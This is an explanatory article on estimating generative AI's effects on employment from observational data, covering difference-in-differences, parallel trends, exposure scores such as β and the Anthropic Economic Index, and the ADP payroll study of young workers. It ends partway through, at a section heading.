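# Estimating AI's effects on work and society from observational data, and whether such estimates could warn of human disempowerment

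## What a causal claim from observational data requires

Since late 2022, economists have been trying to measure how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, pay and the way firms organize work. Much of their evidence is observational. It comes from payroll files, tax registers, unemployment claims and surveys, which record what happened as employers and workers chose whether to use AI. In an experiment, a researcher would assign AI by lottery, so that people with it and people without it differed only by chance. Nobody can do that with whole occupations or a national labour market, so economists rely on carefully chosen comparisons, using methods familiar from the study of laws and public programmes. Researchers who worry about the long-run risks of AI think such estimates might also show people losing influence over their economy and institutions while there is still time to act.

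### The outcome nobody observes

The effect of AI on a job is the difference between what happened to that job and what would have happened to it without AI. Suppose a translation agency employed nine people in 2024. Without chatbots, it might have employed twelve, or eight. Payroll records, however extensive, don't include the number it would have employed without chatbots.

Statisticians describe the problem with *potential outcomes*. Each worker, firm or occupation has an outcome with AI, written Y(1), and an outcome without it, written Y(0). The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the data only ever contain one of the two. Since the effect on a single job is out of reach, researchers aim for an average. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the statistical literature, define the usual target, the average effect on the affected group:

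average effect on the affected = E[ Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1 ]

E stands for an average, the subscript 2 for the period after the cause arrived, and D = 1 restricts the average to the units that the cause reached. The average of Y₂(1) for those units can be computed directly from the records. The difficulty is in estimating the average of Y₂(0) for the same units.

An estimated average effect also depends on how the units are weighted. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, uses the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which many states extended to more adults in 2014. If every county counts equally, the guide's simplest estimate is that the extension raised deaths among working-age adults by 0.1 per 100,000. If counties are weighted by population, the estimate is that it lowered them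 by 2.6 per 100,000. The first figure describes the average county and the second the average adult, so neither is a mistake. Researchers studying AI must likewise choose between estimating its effect on the average occupation and on the average worker.

### Four invented numbers

A hypothetical country counts its young workers every October. Some work in occupations with high *exposure* to AI, such as translation, bookkeeping and customer support. High exposure means that AI could do, or already does, many of the occupation's tasks, whether or not a particular employer chooses to use it. Others work in less exposed occupations, such as roofing and nursing. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of jobs.

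| | October 2022 | October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 120 | 114 | −6 |
| Less exposed occupations | 80 | 84 | +4 |

A before-and-after comparison of the exposed occupations yields a loss of 6,000 jobs, but only on the assumption that nothing else changed in two years. A comparison of the two groups in 2024 alone puts the exposed occupations 30,000 jobs ahead, which merely reflects that they were larger to begin with. *Difference-in-differences* uses all four numbers:

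effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)
= (114 − 120) − (84 − 80) = −10

The estimate is a loss of 10,000 jobs. The missing outcome comes from the less exposed group, which gained 4,000 jobs. If the exposed occupations had gained the same number, they would have had 124,000 jobs, but they had 114,000. Published estimates usually come from a regression, which gives exactly the same result as this subtraction when there are two groups and two periods.

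The step from 120 to 124 rests on the assumption of *parallel trends*, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Exposed occupations can still be bigger, better paid and full of graduates, because the subtraction removes the effect of any permanent differences between the groups. If a lottery had decided which occupations were exposed, parallel trends would hold on average, but here the researcher has to argue for them. Baker and colleagues call the assumption "fundamentally untestable", since no one can observe how the exposed occupations would have changed without AI.

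Suppose it fails. Interest rates rose sharply over the same two years, say, and hit the employers of bookkeepers and translators harder than the employers of nurses, so that exposed occupations would have lost 5,000 jobs with no AI at all. The missing outcome is then 115,000 and the true effect of AI is a loss of 1,000. The four numbers in the table have not changed, and the formula still gives −10:

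estimate = true effect + (exposed trend without AI − less exposed trend without AI)
−10 = −1 + (−5 − 4)

Interest rates are a *confounder* here, meaning another cause of the outcome that is associated with exposure. Confounding can also make the estimate too small. If exposed occupations would have gained 9,000 jobs without AI, then AI reduced employment by 15,000 jobs, more than the estimated 10,000.

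The estimate also depends on whether changes in employment are measured in jobs or in percentages. Employment fell by 5% in the exposed occupations and rose by 5% in the less exposed ones. If both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without AI, the exposed occupations would have reached 126,000 jobs, and the loss is 12,000. Trends that are parallel in numbers of jobs are generally not parallel in percentages, and the data do not show which assumption is right.

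Roth and colleagues point out two further conditions that are often left implicit. The first is that nobody reacted in advance. If employers expecting AI had already held back 3,000 hires by October 2022, the starting figure of 120 is too low and the estimate misses those jobs. The second is that there are no *spillovers*, which are effects of AI on workers whom the study counts as unaffected. If 2,000 young people whom AI kept out of translation became nurses instead, the less exposed group would have gained only 2,000 jobs without AI, and the true loss is 8,000.

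### Probing the comparison

More years of data allow an *event study*, which repeats the calculation for each period before and after the event, always comparing against the last period before the event. Here are two invented histories for the same country, in thousands of jobs relative to October 2022, both ending at −10.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat before the event | +1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
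| Falling before the event | +10 | +5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |

In the flat history, the two groups moved roughly together until late 2022 and then diverged. In the falling history, the exposed occupations had been losing 5,000 jobs a year relative to the other group all along, and the event did not change that trend. A divergence that begins before the supposed cause is called a *pre-trend*, and it is the most common reason to disbelieve a difference-in-differences estimate.

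A flat line before the event is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the assumption is about the years after the event, when a new confounder may arrive. Noisy data can also hide a pre-trend. In the Medicaid example of Baker and colleagues, none of the estimates for the years before 2014 is statistically significant, yet they average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, which is larger than all but one of the estimates for the years after. They advise against judging such charts by eye and favour methods that measure how large a violation of the assumption the conclusion could survive. One such method, from the econometricians Rambachan and Roth, allows the groups to drift apart after the event by as much per year as they ever did before it. In the flat history the largest yearly movement was 2,000 jobs, so over two years the estimate of −10,000 becomes a range from −14,000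 to −6,000. In the falling history the largest movement was 5,000, and the range runs from −20,000 to 0.

Another defence against confounding is to find people affected by the confounder but not by the cause. Suppose each group had as many older workers as young ones, and older workers lost 2,000 jobs in exposed occupations and gained 2,000 in the others. Their difference-in-differences is −4. A *triple difference* subtracts this from the figure for the young: −10 − (−4) = −6. If interest rates hurt bookkeepers of all ages alike, the subtraction removes the effect of interest rates. The triple difference replaces the original parallel trends assumption with the assumption that, without AI, the gap in trends between exposed and less exposed occupations would have been the same for young and old workers.

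The triple difference suits policies with an eligibility rule. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes it for programmes that some states introduce and that only part of the population, such as women, can use. AI has no such rule, and older bookkeepers have chatbots too. If some of them lost their jobs because of AI, the triple difference subtracts that effect along with the confounder and estimates only the extra effect on the young.

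The four numbers are seldom exact, though all of this treats them as if they were. If they come from a sample, another sample would have given somewhat different ones. The *standard error* measures how far the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. If the standard error is 3,000 jobs, the 95 percent *confidence interval*, in thousands of jobs, is −10 ± 1.96 × 3, or −15.9 to −4.1. Over many repetitions of the study, 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true value of whatever the formula estimates. If the standard error were 6,000 jobs, the interval would run from −21.8 to +1.8, which is compatible with no effect and equally with a loss twice as large as the estimate.

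Even researchers with a register of every worker in the country report an uncertainty interval, because occupations have good and bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. For the same reason, a million payroll records can contain less information than their number suggests. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating the standard error at the level at which the cause varies. Exposure to AI varies by occupation, so the number of occupations matters more than the number of workers.

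The interval accounts only for chance. In the version of the example where interest rates caused most of the drop, the true effect was −1, well outside the interval of −15.9 to −4.1. More data would only have narrowed the interval around a biased estimate.

### ChatGPT's release as an event

A before-and-after design needs a date. For generative AI, most studies use OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares wages before and after that month in the quarters of American occupations most and least exposed to AI, using an exposure index that predates the release. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses the launch to compare Danish workers who took up chatbots with workers who did not. In education research, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large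 University* (2026) also uses the release, treating it as "an unexpected and widespread shock" to university courses.

The date is useful because it is precise and it surprised most people, which limits how much they could react in advance. Individual employers also didn't choose it, whereas a firm that chooses when to buy AI tools may already be growing or shrinking.

Still, the effects of a law or a factory closure are much easier to estimate than those of ChatGPT's release. When a factory closes, one town loses jobs in a known week while the next town keeps its own. With Medicaid, 22 states extended eligibility in 2014, others followed in later years, and ten had still not done so a decade later, so researchers could compare states with and without the policy. ChatGPT became available to every occupation at once. Baker and colleagues note that once all units have received a treatment,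 the standard assumptions no longer identify its effect. Studies of AI therefore compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that their design allows the less exposed occupations to receive AI too, as long as they receive less of it. This comparison cancels out any effect common to both groups, a gap that economists call the *missing intercept*.

AI use also spread slowly. More than three years after the release, fewer than one-fifth of American firms used AI in any capacity, according to Census Bureau figures cited in a Brookings Institution review of the evidence. An "after" period that begins in December 2022 therefore consists largely of months in which most firms did not use AI.

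The technology also kept changing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the launch was a jump in public awareness rather than in capability, which had been rising for years. They cite estimates that the length of the longest task AI models can complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. An average over 2023 to 2026 therefore blends the effects of different tools. The "before" period also included some generative AI. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, entered technical preview in June 2021, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses that date to separate programmers who learned their craft with such tools from those who learned without them. Frank and colleagues add that employers hire according to what they expect AI to do, which also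 casts doubt on the no-advance-reaction condition.

These weaknesses particularly limit event studies. A law that takes effect on a fixed day should cause a sudden change in the outcome, which few confounders can produce. The effect of a technology that spreads and improves over years should be gradual, which makes it hard to distinguish from the effect of a slow decline in an industry or a long period of high interest rates.

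### Why the timing of evidence matters

Getting a convincing estimate early matters most when the harm might be permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation on which all three depend. It argues that the loss could become "effectively irreversible" because people would also lose the economic and political leverage they would need to reverse it. In ordinary labour policy, governments can usually wait for better studies, because a government that learns late that AI has cut entry-level hiring can still pay for retraining or change its taxes. But if the harm includes losing the power to respond, a rough estimate beforehand may be far more useful than a precise one afterwards. Early estimates, however, have to pick out small effects with wide confidence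 intervals. Waiting lets the effects grow, but it also lengthens the period over which parallel trends must hold, and Baker and colleagues point out that this assumption becomes stronger with every year a study adds.

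## Choosing a measure of AI exposure or use

The invented example assumed that translators and bookkeepers are more exposed to AI than nurses and roofers. Researchers must choose a measure to sort workers this way. Some measures rate what AI could do in a job, and others record how people or firms actually use it. The choice can change the size of an estimated effect and sometimes its sign.

### Ratings of what AI could do

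Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judge whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up each kind of work. A task is rated E1, worth 1 point, if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality; E2, worth 0.5, if that would also require software built around the model; and E0, worth 0, otherwise. An occupation's score, β (beta), is the average over its tasks, with double weight for those O*NET lists as core to the job.

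Here is the calculation for a bookkeeper, with invented tasks and ratings.

| Task | Rating | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the books against bank statements | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Assigning expenses to accounts | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Writing to customers about unpaid bills | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting and depositing cash | E0 | 0 | 2 |
| Summarizing the month for the owner | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting the post | E0 | 0 | 1 |

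β = (1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.5

The score would be 0.3 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.7 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues publish both variants as lower and upper bounds. For American work as a whole in 2023, the lower bound was about 15% of tasks, with a chatbot alone, and the upper bound was 47 to 56%, with added software.

The researchers acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations they rated. Human and GPT-4 ratings matched about two-thirds of the time, and the two sets of scores for what a chatbot could do alone had a correlation of only 0.22. A high β also doesn't show whether AI would replace a bookkeeper or make her more productive, or whether her employer has bought any AI tools.

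Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, rate abilities instead of tasks. They take ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents judged how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of the ten answers is the ability's exposure, A, and an occupation's score is the average of A across abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in the job:

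score = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

The version of the score adapted to chatbots sets the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones. This is convenient for anyone who had used the old scores, but a study using this index can hardly separate the effects of chatbots from those of other AI.

### Records of conversations with AI

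Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures what people use its Claude models for. A classifier matches each anonymized conversation to the nearest O*NET task, and an occupation's score is the share of conversations that match its tasks. The index also separates automation from augmentation. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the task with little further input, either in a single instruction ("translate this document") or in a loop of corrections. Conversations in which the user stays more involved count as augmentation.

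Economists value this split because neither β nor the index of Felten and colleagues makes it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses it to separate occupations where AI mostly substitutes for workers from those where it mostly complements them. But the label describes a conversation, not its effect on the worker's job. For example, a translator who hands whole documents to Claude and checks the results may end up with more clients.

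Claude's users also differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of those through business channels, but only 3.4% of American employment. The index also doesn't record the user's own job. Managers made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for other things. Matching conversations to tasks adds further errors. Yin and Ogut cite a finding that the method assigns more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, since much of its work now consists of long autonomous sessions.

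Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined these records with β in a score they call *observed exposure*. A task counts only if it is feasible under β and appears often enough in work-related conversations. Automated use gets full weight and augmenting use gets half. The score is the average across tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 30% of her time assigning expenses, which users do together with Claude, and 10% writing to customers, which they hand over entirely. Her other tasks are too rare in the records to count. Her observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25, half her β.

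The gap is often larger. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are within reach of AI according to β, while observed exposure covers 33%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero. Observed exposure may be closer to actual use than β is, but it only covers use of one company's products. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.64 between observed exposure and the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues across 756 occupations, but they agree partly because observed exposure is calculated using those ratings. For the same reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that such hybrid scores can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

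The measures also use different units. According to Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026), computer programmers score 1.272 on the index of Felten and colleagues, 0.9 on that of Eloundou and colleagues and 0.061 on the Anthropic Economic Index. They score 0.75 on observed exposure. Effects "per point of exposure" are therefore hard to compare across studies, and researchers commonly report the effect of one standard deviation of the score, its typical spread across occupations or workers.

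### Asking workers about their hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure AI use by asking workers directly. Their Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, covers whether respondents use generative AI for their job, for how much of their working time, and how much time it saves them. Based on these answers, Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that employed adults spent 4.1 to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. The time saved was smaller, at 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

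Counts of users give a very different impression. A Gallup poll from February 2026 found that half of American employees used AI at work, including 28% who used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, 2026). Someone who asks a chatbot one question a year and someone who works with it all day both count as users, so hours are a better guide to how much labour AI could have affected so far.

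The survey's main weakness is its size. Each wave in 2024 had 2,500 to 5,000 responses, which leaves only a few people in most occupations. Even broad groups are noisy. In life, physical and social science occupations, the share of hours assisted by AI rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). Habits probably did not change that fast. Workers can also use AI without knowing it when it is part of other software. For studying replacement, the most serious problem is that the survey covers only the hours of people who still have jobs. If a firm replaced its bookkeepers with software that ran unattended, nobody would report those hours as AI use.

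### What firms report, buy and advertise for

The main official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects answers every two weeks from a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into panels. Only 10 to 15% respond. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. The bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17%, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. A researcher who overlooked the new wording would mistake this for a sudden 70% rise in adoption. By February 2026 the share was 18%.

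Definitions matter even more across surveys. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9 to 78%. The highest comes from a survey of executives that counted robots and autonomous vehicles as AI. In that survey, 54% of the American firms used language models to generate text. Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how much a firm does with AI. Among businesses that told the Census Bureau they had used AI to automate tasks, 71% said they had automated a small number. The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey asks more detailed questions about AI, but not every year, and the answers are about two years old when published.

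Spending records are more objective. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, can see which of its customers pay for AI. The share that do rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026. This is far above the official figure, largely because Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. Payments show when a firm began buying AI, but they miss employees who use free chatbots or pay for their own.

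Where surveys and invoices are unavailable, researchers infer AI adoption from job advertisements. One study that Goldschlag describes classified firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. This misses every firm that adopts AI without hiring a specialist. It is also a problem when hiring is the outcome, because only firms that advertise jobs can count as adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that AI makes it easier to produce advertisements, including for jobs that employers have less intention of filling.

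### How errors in the measure change the estimate

Suppose that true exposure varies across occupations with a standard deviation of 0.20, about the spread of β, and that each full point of exposure lowers employment growth by 10 percentage points. The researcher has only a score, which equals true exposure plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. With plenty of data, the regression settles on

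estimate = true effect × Var(exposure) / [Var(exposure) + Var(error)]
= −10 × 0.0400 / (0.0400 + 0.0225) = −6.4

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Some occupations near the top of the ranking are there by mistake, and their employment behaves like that of less exposed jobs, which dilutes the contrast. Economists call this *attenuation*. Adding more workers to the data does nothing to reduce it.

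Real scores could be much noisier. Across 333 occupations, the exposure score in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) has a correlation of only 0.22 with the share of workers who report using AI, even after a correction for error. If both were equally noisy measures of the same quantity, with unrelated errors, the estimated effect would be 22% of the true effect. That figure is too pessimistic to use as a correction, because AI can suit a job whose workers haven't taken it up, but it indicates how much of the effect an estimate could miss.

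Attenuation is at least predictable, because random error never makes the effect look larger on average. Error related to education or pay is worse. Suppose that raters give graduate jobs too high a score, and that graduate jobs are also doing badly or well for reasons unrelated to AI. Let c be the difference in employment growth, from those other causes, that goes with each point of overrating. If the errors are still unrelated to true exposure, then

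estimate = 0.64 × true effect + 0.36 × c

In a slump for graduates with c = −20, the estimate is −13.6, which overstates the true effect of −10. In a boom with c = +20, the estimate is +0.8, so AI appears to create jobs. Yin and Ogut find that people with higher incomes and more education are overrepresented among AI platform users, so scores from conversation records are likely to produce such errors.

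*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how easily such an error can go unnoticed. A language model labelled LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. The advertisements it labelled as remote passed a check, because the mistakes were among those it labelled as not remote. The estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Farahat suggests having someone check samples from both groups without seeing the labels, which would work equally well for exposure ratings.

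Errors can also depend on exposure itself. Conversation records exaggerate the contrast between occupations if the most exposed workers are also the likeliest to use the platform. For this case Yin and Ogut derive

estimate = true effect × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises with each point of true exposure, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining noise. With the numbers above, κ = 1.78 and λ = 1 gives −6.4 again. If the score doubles the true differences in exposure (λ = 2) and κ stays the same, the estimate is −4.4. If the score halves them (λ = 0.5) and has little noise (κ = 10), the estimate is −14.3.

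### Old scores and rival scores

β describes what language models could do in early 2023. Eloundou and colleagues counted the ability to handle images as added software, for example, and ordinary chatbots have since acquired it. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that these same scores have become a central input to the debate about the future of work.

As AI improves, a fixed score can misstate the differences in exposure between occupations as well as understate exposure overall. Suppose that AI agents can now do both of the bookkeeper's E2 tasks without special software. Her β should rise from 0.5 to 0.7, while a translator's stays at 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. If a one-unit increase in β still lowers employment growth by 10 percentage points, growth in the two occupations now differs by 2 points. A study using the old scores would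 divide those 2 points by 0.4 and estimate an effect of −5 points per unit of β, half the true effect.

Newer scores have other problems. Between the first and fifth releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, fourteen months apart, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this movement to changes in who was using Claude. A score measured after the event can also be affected by the outcome the study is trying to explain. For example, translators who have lost their jobs no longer ask Claude to translate for work.

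To find out how much the choice of exposure score matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression on 13.1 million American survey records from 2015 to 2024 and changed only the source of the conversation data. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's earliest consumer release, and 0.22 points using its latest. When they replaced consumer conversations with those from business channels, the estimate turned positive but was not statistically significant. Reweighting occupations to their share of the workforce shrank the estimate by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for a score from Microsoft's Copilot. However, the reweighting tends to move large occupations such as cashiers up the ranking, so it isn't a neutral correction. When applied to raw conversation shares, it leaves only the size of each occupation.

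Task ratings are no more stable. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Depending on which model's scores were used, the estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4, and a county-level estimate went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. Two teams could publish conflicting findings from the same employment data, each with a narrow confidence interval, because the intervals don't include uncertainty in the exposure scores.

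American exposure ratings also apply poorly to other countries, especially low-income ones. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate the same tasks under the conditions of 124 economies. For 43.2% of the ratings in low-income countries, the task counted as exposed by the American standard but not by the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

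### Matching the measure to the question

For an event study around the release of ChatGPT, task ratings such as β are a reasonable default. They describe the content of jobs, so later changes in employment can't affect them. Researchers should repeat the estimate with ratings from several models, because the choice of rater matters so much. Researchers who want to know whether AI replaces workers or assists them can use the conversation records, preferably from more than one platform and with a workforce-weighted version as well.

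Worker surveys are the best source for estimating how much of a country's work people now do with AI, and for judging whether an estimated job loss is plausible given that amount. They are too small to rank individual occupations by AI use. Business surveys are needed to study what happens inside firms, ideally linked to the same firms' payroll records. Goldschlag urges the statistical agencies to make that link. Spending data are useful when the month of adoption matters, and job advertisements are a fallback for studies of outcomes other than hiring.

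Measures closer to actual use are not always better, because employers can respond to AI before they adopt it. If a firm stops hiring translators because AI might soon do the work, an adoption measure would put that firm in the comparison group, whereas an exposure score would count its translators as exposed. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both kinds of measure for this reason.

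## Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs in payroll and administrative records

In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment was falling among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI. They called these workers canaries in the coal mine. Their study groups occupations by exposure score and tracks employment in each group using records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. They published a revision in August 2026, with data through June of that year. The study is a good case to work through because it applies a very simple form of difference-in-differences to unusually detailed and timely records.

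### The payroll sample

ADP handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study keeps only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. This prevents a client joining or leaving ADP from being mistaken for a change in employment, but it also excludes every firm that opened, closed or changed payroll provider in those years. A second, smaller panel goes back to January 2018 to show trends from before the pandemic.

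ADP matches more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes, and the researchers then assign each occupation β, the task-based exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues. About 30% of the records have no job title, so where possible the researchers fill in the same worker's title from another month. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 when these titles are filled in and by 8% when they are not.

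The fifths divide occupations rather than workers. In the version of the data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes online, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38.3% of the workers in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%. Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists are in the most exposed fifth, while cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers are in the least exposed. Oddly, the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth is chief executives, so ADP has probably given some job titles the wrong occupation code.

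### From two percentages to a 19% shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the less exposed ones with 110. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have ended with 110 as well:

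shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Subtracting the growth rates instead (−11 − 10) gives a gap of 21 percentage points. The 19% expresses the gap as a share of the jobs the exposed group would have had by June 2026, while the 21 points express the same gap as a share of the jobs it had in 2022.

Young people's total employment fell by only about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11%. The two most exposed fifths of occupations had about 57% of young people's jobs in 2022, so their 11% decline removed roughly 6% of the age group's jobs (0.57 × 11). The less exposed occupations grew by 10%, which added back roughly 4% (0.43 × 10).

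The gap is even smaller in the workforce as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 had 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's data, so the missing jobs amount to about 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.9% of the total. Employment at all ages rose by 6% over the period, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. Accordingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list as their first finding that they see no widespread job losses from AI.

The divergence among young workers appears across many occupations, not just a few large ones. About 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth gained young workers, compared with about 30% in the most exposed fifth. The divergence also appears when β is replaced with any of five other exposure scores, with young people's employment in the most exposed fifth falling by 10 to 13%. This consistency is reassuring, given how much the choice of score changed Yin and Ogut's estimates.

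### Older workers as a check

Older workers can help to rule out confounders, as in the triple difference. For example, if banks had been moving their bookkeeping abroad since 2022, they would need fewer American bookkeepers of every age. Economists call such a comparison group a *placebo* because it should show no effect if the explanation under study is right, and a similar effect if the rival explanation is right.

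For each age group, the researchers estimated how much faster or slower employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. They used the longer panel and gave larger occupations more weight.

| Age | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
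| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

For the youngest group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −25 to −11 points. None of the other estimates is distinguishable from zero.

The check works only against causes that affect all ages alike, and a general slowdown in hiring does not. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, point out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the group aged 22 to 25. Its members leave it by turning 26, and it depends on new hires to replace them, whereas older groups refill as colleagues age into them. (Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the question.)

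A general fall in hiring would shrink the young workforce in less exposed occupations too. But exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them later, and this can make the same fall in hiring look like an effect of AI. In a simplified example, plumbing (less exposed) and accounting (exposed) each hire 100 people a year, and nobody ever quits. Plumbers start at 18 and accountants at 22, so each occupation has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If a recession halves hiring in both for two years, the number of accountants in that age group falls to 50 + 50 + 100 + 100 = 300. There are still 400 plumbers aged 22 to 25, because the missing recruits would be only 18 and 19. Neither occupation has lost workers over 25. A researcher would therefore find a 25% shortfall among young workers in the exposed occupation and none among older ones, although AI played no part.

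Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that a similar divergence appears in occupations where few workers have degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both groups, exposed and less exposed workers start work at more similar ages. The reply is fair, though the sample aged 18 to 21 is small and its employment volatile. The comparison with older workers is therefore strong evidence against the decline of whole occupations as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a hiring slump.

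### Hiring, departures and pay

Employment can fall because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. The researchers count a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who was not on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount a year earlier.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups, in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would cause. The divergence between exposed and less exposed young workers comes from a gap in hiring rates that opened after 2022.

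Layoff statistics would miss a fall in hiring. A firm that takes on four trainees instead of six announces no layoffs, and the two people it didn't hire may never appear in its records. Other firms may also be laying off workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment insurance claims with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates.

Pay changed much less than employment. The ADP records include base salaries but not the bonuses, overtime and shares that make up much of the pay in highly exposed, well-paid jobs. Average salaries can also mislead, because they rise when a firm stops hiring juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, salaries grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among young new hires,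 starting salaries showed no clear relationship with exposure.

If fewer young workers had applied, firms would probably have had to offer them more money, and on average they did not. This suggests that employers wanted fewer young workers. Software development may be a partial exception, since young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than their older colleagues' for a time. Flat pay is consistent with a fall in demand because employers are often slow to cut salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI may raise pay when it automates the simple parts of a job, because the remaining work takes more expertise, and lower pay when it automates the expert parts.

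### Automating and complementary use

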